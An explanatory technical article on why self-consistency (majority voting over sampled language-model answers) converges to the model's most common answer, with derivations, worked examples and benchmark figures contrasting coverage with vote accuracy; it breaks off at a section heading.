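# Why majority voting and self-consistency break down as the number of sampled answers grows

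## How voting over sampled answers works

Self-consistency, which many papers call majority voting, means sampling many answers to the same question from a language model and returning the most common one. It needs no extra training and no second model to score the answers, so anyone who can generate more samples can use it. The vote also gives the share of samples that agree, which people often read as a measure of how far to trust the result.

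Voting over sampled answers relies on the assumption that a model's correct attempts reach the same answer while its mistakes are spread across different ones. Voting helps when this is true, but it can reduce accuracy when the mistakes also concentrate on one answer, because as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model produces most often, whether or not it is correct.

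### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

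$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one token's logit is one unit above another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature $T=1$, and about 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding, and in theory it returns the same text every time. A hosted model's output can still vary in practice, because each request shares a batch with other users' requests and successive requests may run on different processors, which shifts the logits a little. Voting relies on the deliberate randomness of a temperature above zero. One different token early in a solution can change the rest of it, sometimes including the answer.

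Two other settings cut off unlikely tokens, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Changing any of these settings can change how often each final answer appears. The best temperature varies by question, but according to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), most practical systems still use one temperature for every sample.

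For a fixed question and settings, the probability of each possible final answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it. These probabilities form the *answer distribution*. Sampling the model $K$ times gives $K$ independent draws from this distribution, and $K$ is called the *sampling budget*.

### The procedure, step by step

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and replaces greedy decoding with a vote over sampled answers. In one example, the model must find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy solution subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution computed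 60 − 20 − 15, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got the correct answer, 25 miles.

The first step is to draw $K$ complete responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 at 0.7. Researchers draw fewer responses when each one takes a lot of compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response and worked mostly with pools of ten, at temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0.

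Next, a parser extracts the final answer from each response and discards the reasoning. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". The parser also has to put equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 in one category. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, add a sensible condition: the rule that decides whether two answers match must not consult the answer key. (Answers in free prose make this step much harder, since two sentences can share a meaning and hardly a word.)

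Some responses contain no readable answer. Bahuguna's parser, which makes five passes over each response, still failed on 0.5% of the samples from one model and 1.4% from the other, and he dropped those before voting. Dropping them can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose one of three samples is correct and the other two are unreadable. If the unreadable samples are dropped, the correct answer wins. If each counts as a separate wrong answer, there is a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer a third of the time.

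Then comes the count. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the extracted answers, the vote returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_i=a],$$

which is the answer $a$ with the most matches among the samples. Every sample has one vote, however good or bad its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this scored 74.1% against 74.4% for the plain count. The model rated nearly all its own solutions as about equally likely, so the weights had little to add.

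The name "majority voting" is misleading because self-consistency requires only a *plurality* (more votes than any other answer), not a *majority* (more than half of all votes). The two are equivalent when there are two possible answers and an odd number of votes, but with many possible answers, a plurality can be a small share of the votes.

Last, the procedure needs a rule for ties. Gui and colleagues pick at random among the tied answers, as do Del and colleagues. Bahuguna takes the first alphabetically. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives every answer a fixed priority in advance. How often ties occur depends on the kind of question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports ties in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions.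 That study broke ties in favour of the lowest-numbered answer, which on AIME can favour small numbers.

When a coin toss breaks ties, a vote over $K=2$ samples is exactly as accurate as a single sample, so voting can first change accuracy at $K=3$. If a single sample is right with probability $p$, two samples are both right with probability $p^2$. Exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the coin toss picks it half the time. The total is $p^2+p(1-p)=p$.

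In the original results, compared with greedy decoding, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra problems of AQuA, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning. These figures are dated, since they describe models from 2020 to 2022, but they set expectations for the method.

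### Three example questions

Three invented questions illustrate the remaining terms. On question A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 32% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, with the other 38% spread thinly over many answers. On question C, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, with the other 20% also spread thinly over many answers.

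The *modal answer* is the most probable answer in the answer distribution. It is correct on questions A and B and wrong on C. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) defines the *margin* as the probability of the modal answer minus that of the second most probable answer. Both are properties of the model and its settings, and nobody observes them directly. A user sees only a few votes. The votes below show one plausible draw of ten samples for each question.

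| Question | Modal answer | Margin | Votes in one draw of ten | The vote returns | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right (40%) | 30 points | right 4; one wrong answer 2; four others 1 each | the right answer | 40% |
| B | right (32%) | 2 points | right 3; main rival 3; four others 1 each | a coin toss between the two leaders | 30% |
| C | wrong (50%) | 20 points | right 3; main rival 5; two others 1 each | the wrong answer | 50% |

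Another ten samples would give different counts. On B especially, one vote moving either way decides the outcome. On A, the right answer wins with four votes out of ten, which is a plurality but not a majority. The samples on C form a *wrong consensus*, meaning a set of samples whose winning answer is wrong.

In all three draws, at least one of the ten samples is right, which is typical. The chance of this is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, or 99.4% for A, 97.9% for B and 97.2% for C. *Coverage*, also written pass@K, is the fraction of questions for which at least one of the $K$ samples is correct. It can be high even when the vote does badly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) separates coverage from *selection*, which means returning one answer without knowing which sample is right. Someone with a reliable checker, such as a proof assistant for formal proofs, can find a correct sample whenever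 there is one. A vote has no checker, so on question C the three correct samples lose to five incorrect ones.

### The agreement share and its two uses

The last column of the table gives the *agreement share*, the fraction of the $K$ samples that give the winning answer:

$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a].$$

The answer with the largest share of the votes wins, and the size of that share also serves as a confidence score. In the paper that introduced self-consistency, Wang and colleagues found that the share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that low agreement could give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

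These two uses can fail separately. A user might accept an answer only if at least half the samples agree on it. On question A, the vote picks the right answer, but its share is only 40%, so the user rejects it. On question B, if the coin toss picks the wrong answer, its low share of 30% still leads the user to reject it. On question C, the wrong answer has exactly half the votes, so the user accepts it. Ranking the three results by agreement puts the wrong answer to C first, above the right answer to A.

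The share is also imprecise when few answers are sampled. With one sample it is always 100%, with two it is either 50% or 100%, and with five it can take only five values. Del and colleagues call its precision coarse and dependent on $K$, so they do not treat it as a probability of being right, and test only whether correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### The belief that more samples can only help

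Wang and colleagues measured LaMDA-137B's accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples, and reported that more samples gave consistently better results on arithmetic and commonsense tasks. They also noted that accuracy levels off quickly in most cases, and suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples. It is easy to conclude from such results that an extra sample may waste money but cannot lower accuracy. Bahuguna describes this as the usual attitude, with people treating voting as a safe boost that will do at least as well as a single sample.

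There is a mathematical argument behind the belief, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the standard version. Assume that each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that $p$ is above one half. For an odd number of samples, the probability that more than half of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{K-j},$$

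and this tends to 1 as $K$ grows. With $p=0.6$ it is 60% for one sample, 64.8% for three and 68.3% for five. The reasoning is that of Condorcet's jury theorem, which is far older than language models, and there is nothing wrong with it as mathematics.

The condition $p>0.5$ applies to each question separately, so the guarantee may not hold for every question in a set. It covers none of questions A, B and C, where a single sample is right 40%, 32% and 30% of the time. A benchmark curve shows average accuracy, so it can rise while accuracy falls on many of the questions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on using more computation when answering and concludes that its benefits are "conditional rather than monotonic".

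## What the vote settles on as samples are added

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong or has a probability of only 9%. This result is more general than the jury theorem and applies to questions A, B and C, which the theorem does not cover.

### Proof that the vote converges

Over many independent repetitions of a random trial, the fraction of successes approaches the probability of success. This is the law of large numbers, and the proof relies on little else.

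For a fixed question and fixed sampling settings, let $p(a)$ be the probability that one sample ends in answer $a$, and let $f_K(a)$ be the fraction of $K$ samples that end in $a$.

1. Pick any one answer, such as 25. Each sample either gives 25 or gives something else, so the samples are independent yes-or-no trials. By the law of large numbers, $f_K(25)$ approaches $p(25)$.
2. The same is true of every other answer. There are finitely many of them, because a response has a maximum length and a finite vocabulary, as *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* notes. So for any tolerance, there comes a point after which every fraction stays within that tolerance of its probability.
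3. Let $a^*$ be the modal answer and $\gamma$ its margin, and wait until every fraction is within $\gamma/2$ of its probability. Then for every rival answer $a$,

$$f_K(a^*) > p(a^*)-\frac{\gamma}{2} \;\ge\; p(a)+\frac{\gamma}{2} > f_K(a).$$

4. The modal answer now has more votes than any rival. The vote returns it, and goes on returning it however many samples follow.

On question C the margin is 20 points. Once each answer's share of the votes is less than 10 points from its probability, the main wrong answer has more than 40% of the votes and the right answer has less than 40%, so the wrong answer wins. The number of samples this takes depends on the margin. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

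The proof assumes independent samples from a single answer distribution. If a user changes the prompt or temperature halfway through, or shows the model its earlier answers, the later samples come from a different distribution.

It also assumes that one answer is strictly more probable than every other. If the right answer and a wrong one tie for first place, the margin is zero and the vote never settles. With random tie-breaking, each wins half the time, however many samples there are. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) overlook this case in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, where they state that the vote's accuracy tends to 1 exactly when no answer is more probable than the right one, which would include a tie.

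Voting also requires a rule for deciding which answers match, and that rule can change the winner. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, split evenly between 0.5 and 1/2, a parser that counts the two forms separately gives each 20% of the vote, and a wrong answer with 30% wins.

### Accuracy tends to 1 or 0 on each question

Since the vote converges to a single answer, its accuracy on one question tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. For questions A, B and C, the limits are 1, 1 and 0. Accuracy on B approaches its limit very slowly because B's margin is only 2 points.

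The model gives the right answer almost equally often on B (32%) and C (30%), yet the limits are opposite. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves more generally that, for questions with three or more options, the limit depends on whether the right option is the most probable one, which its probability alone does not determine. With only two options, its probability is enough, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer and the right one is the most probable exactly when its probability exceeds one half.

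A benchmark score is an average over questions. If each question's accuracy tends to 1 or 0, the average tends to the fraction of questions whose modal answer is right:

$$\pi_{\text{mode}}=\frac{\text{number of questions whose modal answer is right}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

On a benchmark made up of A, B and C, a single sample scores 34% on average, and the vote's score approaches two thirds as samples are added. Taking more samples never makes the vote reliably correct on C.

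Voting accuracy approaches $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ as samples are added, but it can be higher when there are few samples. On a benchmark made up only of questions like C, $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ is 0%, but a single sample scores 30% because the vote has not yet settled on all the wrong answers. Bay and Yearick call $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ the modal ceiling and describe it as a limit that voting cannot beat, which is true only for very large budgets. The term "ceiling" is still useful if it means the level that accuracy approaches.

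### Coverage rises while the vote gets worse

On a single question, coverage is the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is right. It equals $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that one sample is right, so it rises towards 1 as $K$ grows if $p$ is above zero. When the model's most likely answer is wrong but $p$ is above zero, adding samples therefore pushes coverage towards 1 and the vote's accuracy towards 0.

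The table shows both on question C. It assumes random tie-breaking, and that none of the thinly spread answers gets more than one vote.

| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 23.7% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 10.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 1% |

A vote over ten samples is already less accurate than a single sample. With 100 samples, about 30 are right, but the vote almost never returns the right answer.

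In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to 30 responses per vote. As they added responses, accuracy rose and then levelled off on problems 1 and 5, but fell steadily on problem 3. The model answered 2 to problem 3 more often than 4, the right answer, so larger votes returned 2 more reliably. They also prove that this must happen whenever some wrong answer is more probable than the right one.

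The experiment is small, with five trials per setting. Human experts marked a solution correct only if its answer was right and its reasoning valid, so the scores do not measure the vote alone. In a separate comparison with 15 responses, voting succeeded on problem 3 in one of five trials, the same as a single response. The stronger evidence is that the model answers 2 more often than 4, since the fall in accuracy follows mathematically from that.

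### How large the gap is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting using two public collections of samples. One came from Beeching, Tunstall and Rush at Hugging Face, who ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 256 times on each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, at a temperature of 0.8.

A single sample was right about 27% of the time. With 256 samples per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) reached 88%, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy had barely changed since about 64 samples. Voting was useful, adding 18 points over a single sample, but on roughly 215 of the 500 problems it returned a wrong answer even though the right one was among the samples.

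The model's answers to each problem were also less varied than 256 samples might suggest. Bay and Yearick computed the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, which equals the number of different answers when all are equally likely and is smaller when a few dominate. Its median across problems was about 13. They suggest it as a rough guide to how many samples a vote needs, but it fails when two answers are close in probability. On question B the effective number is about five, and a vote of five samples chooses between the two leading answers little better than a coin toss would.

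The other collection, from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), is much larger, with 10,000 samples per problem on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. In its GSM8K samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bay and Yearick found that coverage reached 100% but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. So on about one problem in eight, the model could produce the right answer but the vote did not return it. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, coverage was also 100% and the vote's accuracy reached 97%.

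Bay and Yearick give no voting figure for the harder MATH problems in this collection because their parser could read only plain numbers, but Brown and colleagues had scored those problems themselves. They found that going from 100 to 10,000 samples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer: a plain vote, a reward model (a second model that scores each solution), and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement with any of these methods over the same increase in samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

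The difference comes from rare correct answers. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples include a correct solution about 10% of the time, and 10,000 samples almost always do. Coverage then counts the problem as solved, but ten correct samples out of 10,000 don't change the result of the vote.

#### How much coverage means

A large gap does not always mean that a model can nearly solve the problems it misses. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Temperature sampling without a cut-off gives every text some probability, so coverage means little without the number of samples. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample, covered 57% of them with 10,000, but many of those correct answers could be lucky guesses.

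Brown and colleagues tested for lucky guesses by reading 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the right answer on GSM8K. Over 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved. At least in this case, most of the correct samples that lost the vote were real solutions. The check covered one model on grade-school problems, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for Pythia on MATH.

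Guessing matters more on multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares coverage with voting on 500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, using 32 samples per question. Coverage was 22.4 points higher than the vote for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10.8 points higher for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that reasons at length before answering. But picking one of the four options at random 32 times would cover 99.99% of the questions, so the gap on such a test is a poor guide to how much accuracy a better way of choosing answers could gain.

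The answer key can also be wrong. While reading solutions, Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem with an incorrect official answer. It was the only problem in their GSM8K set on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts. They left it out of the samples they released as *Monkey Business*, so the public GSM8K set has 127 problems instead of 128.

### Newer models

The Llama models in these logs are small or old, but two papers from 2026 cover stronger models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 model configurations 80 times on each of 120 problems from four mathematics competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The most accurate was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples per question from that model and two other open reasoning models, on 150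 questions from five competitions in 2025 and 2026. The table shows the results from both papers alongside the older ones.

| Models and questions | Samples | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 (Bay and Yearick) | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K (Bay and Yearick) | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K (Bay and Yearick) | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
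| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, four competitions (Hariri and colleagues) | 80 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| Average of three reasoning models, five competitions (Ma and Zhang) | 16 | not given | 78.4% | 87.7% |

The gap remains but is smaller than for the 1B model. The rows differ in their questions and sample counts, so they do not show how the gap shrinks as models improve. The two GSM8K rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same problems and number of samples. Between them, the gap falls from 13 points to 3.

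For the Qwen model, voting over 80 samples gained less than 3 points over a single sample. Of the 120 problems, the model solved 52 in all 80 attempts, so voting could not improve on a single sample there. It never solved another 10, so no way of choosing among the samples could have helped. Of the 110 problems with at least one correct sample, the vote was right on 94 and wrong on 16.

Hariri and colleagues also collected 80 samples per problem on 186 newer competition problems, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. They used a language model to score each response without seeing the answer key, and returned the highest-scoring one. Accuracy still fell 8 to 16 points short of coverage. Replacing the vote with a scorer can avoid the modal ceiling, but accuracy is then limited by how well the scorer recognises a correct solution.

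Ma and Zhang found that when the vote went wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). A right answer missing from 16 samples might still turn up in a thousand. But with only 16, more than half of these errors can't be fixed by any method that only chooses among the samples.

### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

The vote's plateau does not seem to come from correlation between samples from the same model, so more independent samples would probably not keep it improving. Bay and Yearick tested whether repeated attempts at one problem depend on one another, using the MATH-500 collection, which contains five separate runs of 256 samples per problem. For each problem, they compared the success rate across the five runs and subtracted the variation expected from chance. The remaining correlation was about 0.0007, on a scale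 where 0 means independent attempts and 1 means that the attempts in a run all succeed or all fail together.

The samples behaved almost exactly like independent draws at a fixed success rate, yet the vote's accuracy still stopped rising at 45%. (Bay and Yearick confusingly call this collection a "dependent-draw log".) The test used one small model and looked only at whether each sample was right, but it makes dependence between runs an unlikely explanation. The vote stopped improving because the most common answer to many of the problems was wrong.

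Correlation does matter for a different task, which is estimating how accurate a model is on a type of problem. Some problems are easy and some are hard, so two attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how strong this tendency is across a benchmark. If $s$ is the average success rate and $\theta$ is the success rate on a randomly chosen problem, then

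$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}.$$

Suppose a researcher makes $n$ attempts at one randomly chosen problem and uses the fraction that succeed to estimate $s$. Each attempt adds $s(1-s)$ to the variance of the number of successes. Each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of attempts adds a further $\rho\,s(1-s)$, because the two attempts share a problem. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives the variance of the fraction:

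$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]=\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The *effective number of samples*, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of single attempts at different problems that would give an equally precise estimate. It never exceeds $1/\rho$. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one household gives less information than interviewing one person in each of ten households.

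Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ at between 0.41 and 0.61 in the logs from Brown and colleagues. At those values, ten thousand attempts at one problem add about as much precision as one attempt at each of two problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with $s=0.77$, $\rho=0.47$ and 127 problems, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 3.7 points with one sample per problem and 2.6 points with 10,000. Adding problems is therefore the better way to make the estimate more precise.

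This limit has no bearing on which answer wins a vote. The value of $\rho$ depends only on which attempts are right and which are wrong, so it is the same whether the wrong attempts all give one answer or all give different ones. But how much the wrong attempts agree can decide whether the right answer is the most common.

### Changing what the model answers most often

For a given question, more samples cannot change the vote's limit, but a different prompt, temperature or model can, because each changes the distribution of answers. Bay and Yearick recommend varying the answers more, for example with a higher temperature or a range of prompts. They had not tested whether this raises the accuracy at which voting levels off, but they outlined an experiment to do so.

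More varied samples may not be enough, because a flatter distribution can have the same most common answer. If a new setting cut the main wrong answer to question C from 50% to 40% and the right answer from 30% to 25%, the vote would still converge to the wrong answer, only more slowly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had several models suggest ideas for solving each problem, then added a different idea to GPT-4o-mini's prompt for each sample. On MATH, this raised coverage at 100 samples from 73% to 79%. When they chose answers by voting, however, varying the prompt did not consistently improve on repeating the same one. A single correct sample is enough for coverage, but voting succeeds only if the right answer is more common than every wrong one.

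Ma and Zhang had more success by changing the method. They took the vote over 16 samples, then obtained eight more answers in one of three ways, replacing the original winner only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. When the eight answers came from further reasoning by the same model, they rarely replaced the winner, and at a threshold of seven out of eight they never did. This is roughly what one would expect from more draws from a similar distribution.

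Ma and Zhang also had the model write eight programs to solve the problem, then ran them to get answers. With a threshold of five out of eight, the programs corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.67 right votes wrong. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.59 and made no right votes wrong. The gain is under 3 points, and the experiment does not show whether running code caused it.

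The eight answers could also come from a different model. When that model was more accurate than the original, using its answers changed more votes from wrong to right than from right to wrong at every threshold. But the combination did not clearly beat a vote using only the more accurate model's answers.

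## How a correct answer wins with less than half of the samples

The right answer to question A appears in only 40% of samples, but it wins the vote because no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong, if the mistakes lead to different answers. This happens in much of mathematics, where correct solutions to a problem all give the same answer but mistakes give different ones.

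### From two options to many

The classic result about voting, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, covers only a choice between two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If each voter's probability is below one half, larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

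Human voters rarely satisfy the independence premise, because they share evidence. When a witness lies convincingly, many jurors make the same mistake. Among cases with the same evidence, the jurors' votes may be independent. But if that evidence includes a convincing lie, each juror is probably wrong more often than right, so the competence premise fails instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between the two premises. Sampling from a language model has the same problem. The samples are independent for a fixed question and settings, but on a hard question each may be right less than half of the time.

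With more than two options, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality voting. If voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct option wins tends to 1 as the group grows. This is the convergence result from the previous section, in the case where the most likely answer is correct.

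They also prove that the right option is the most likely winner in a group of any size. If a wrong option wins, swapping its vote count with the right option's gives a more probable result, because the larger count now belongs to the option each voter is more likely to choose. For example, if voters choose the right option 40% of the time and a rival 30% of the time, a 5–3 win for the right option is 1.78 times as probable as a 5–3 win for the rival, with the other votes unchanged. Every win for the rival can be paired with a more probable win for the right option in this way, so the right option wins more often.

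The right option can be the most likely to win and still be unlikely to win. The table gives some of List and Goodin's calculations of how often the right option wins outright, counting ties as failures.

| Chance of a vote for each option, right one first | 11 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49% | 52.7% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
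| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | 97.4% | about 100% |

With 101 voters, the group whose members are right 35% of the time chooses the correct answer much more often than the group whose members are right 51% of the time, because its strongest wrong option trails the correct answer by 15 percentage points, compared with 2 in the other group.

The right answer has an even larger lead on question A, at 30 points. With nine samples and random tie-breaking, the vote on A is right 73.7% of the time, although the right answer gets more than half of the votes only 26.7% of the time. With 100 samples, the vote is right over 99.9% of the time, although the right answer gets a majority less than 2% of the time. The difference also shows up on real problems. Bay and Yearick found that plurality voting reached 45% accuracy on MATH-500, while a strict-majority rule would level off at 20%.

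### Why correct solutions agree

The correct answer can appear in less than half of the samples and still be far more common than any other answer. Suppose, for example, that a solution has ten steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each step can go wrong in only one way, and every combination of errors leads to a different final answer.

If a solution has ten independent steps, each correct with probability 0.9, all ten are correct with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9%. If each step can go wrong in only one way and every combination of errors gives a different answer, the other 65.1% of solutions are spread over 1,023 wrong answers. The most common wrong answers come from a single error, and each has probability $0.9^9\times0.1$, or 3.9%. The right answer is therefore nine times as common as any of these, even though about two thirds of the solutions are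 wrong.

More generally, if step $i$ goes wrong with probability $s_i$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{answer with only slip } i)}=\frac{1-s_i}{s_i}.$$

The right answer leads if every $s_i$ is below one half. Condorcet's condition therefore only has to hold at each step, which is much easier than holding for the whole solution. Real solutions are messier because different slips can produce the same answer and a model can correct an earlier mistake.

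### The same number of mistakes, very different votes

*Which Answers Agree?*, by Gui and colleagues, uses an example to show how much the spread of wrong answers matters. A model has given 20 readable responses to one question, and eight of them are correct. Someone draws nine of the 20 at random, without replacement, and takes a vote, breaking ties at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. A record that marks each response only as right or wrong would be identical in both cases.

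Both figures come from counting the possible draws. There are $\binom{20}{9}=167{,}960$ of them. When the wrong responses all agree, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes, so its chance of winning is

$$\frac{\binom85\binom{12}4+\binom86\binom{12}3+\binom87\binom{12}2+\binom88\binom{12}1}{\binom{20}9}=\frac{34{,}420}{167{,}960}=20.5\%.$$

When the wrong responses all differ, each gets at most one vote, so two correct responses are enough to win. At least two correct responses appear in 163,780 draws, or 97.5%. Another 3,960 draws contain exactly one correct response, which ties with eight wrong ones and wins a ninth of the time, adding about 0.3 percentage points. The remaining 220 draws contain no correct response.

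The same counting works for less extreme cases, such as the two in the middle of this table.

| Answers given by the 12 wrong responses | Accuracy with nine votes |
|---|---|
| One answer, 12 times | 20.5% |
| Three answers, four times each | 70.3% |
| Six answers, twice each | 89.1% |
| Twelve answers, once each | 97.8% |

A single response from this pool is right 40% of the time in every row. Voting halves that accuracy in the top row and more than doubles it in the bottom row.

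#### Upper and lower bounds

Gui and colleagues prove that the top and bottom rows are the worst and best cases for any pool. Let $R$ be the number of correct responses among the $K$ drawn. If every response is readable and all correct responses give the same answer, the vote's accuracy is at least

$$P(R>K-R)+\tfrac12P(R=K-R)$$

and at most

$$P(R\ge 2)+\tfrac1K P(R=1).$$

Merging two wrong answers into one never helps the right answer. For the same set of samples, the right answer loses if the merged answer has more votes. If they have equal votes, the right answer faces either one more tied rival or the same tie as before. Otherwise, the merge doesn't change the result. Splitting a wrong answer reverses a merge, so it never hurts the right answer. Repeated merging therefore leads to the worst case for the right answer, a single wrong answer, and repeated splitting leads to the best case,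 in which every wrong response is different.

When a multiple-choice question has fewer wrong options than there are wrong responses, some of the wrong responses must match. The best case is then an even split of the wrong responses among the wrong options, so the 70.3% in the table is the highest possible accuracy for this pool on a four-option question. With two options, the wrong responses must all match, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

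#### Why logs should keep the answers

Researchers often publish which responses were right without the answers themselves. Gui and colleagues measured how much information this loses, using 80 stored responses per question from four model configurations on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. With nine votes, right-or-wrong labels alone left the vote's accuracy uncertain by 16 to 33 points. Adding the number of unreadable responses reduced this uncertainty to between 11 and 21 points, and adding the number of options reduced it to between 8 and 14.

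That is still too wide for many comparisons. For example, gpt-oss-20b had true voting accuracies of 39.1%, 45.5% and 47.7% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The narrowest of the three ranges was 9.9 points wide, more than the 8.6 points between the lowest and highest accuracies.

The labels are also a poor guide to whether more votes would help. To compare 9 votes with 17, Gui and colleagues calculated the change in accuracy for every way of dividing the wrong responses among the options. Using the same division for both vote counts made the range of possible changes about 78% narrower than finding a separate accuracy range for each count and subtracting them. But the range for the average change still included zero for all four SuperGPQA pools and 13 of 14 pools from other tests. The actual gains on SuperGPQA were only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

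If the log records how many times each answer occurs, the uncertainty disappears. Gui and colleagues give an efficient way to average the vote over every possible draw. For each possible number $r$ of correct responses in a draw, the method counts the ways to choose the rest so that no wrong answer appears more than $r$ times, and it keeps track of ties. This exact calculation was faster than an estimate from 2,000 random draws in 14 of 15 tests.

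The counts depend on the rule for matching answers. On one MATH problem, four correct responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the parser treated them as different answers. The results describe the stored responses, so they predict votes on new samples only if the new samples come independently from the same distribution.

### Whole-number answers and multiple choice

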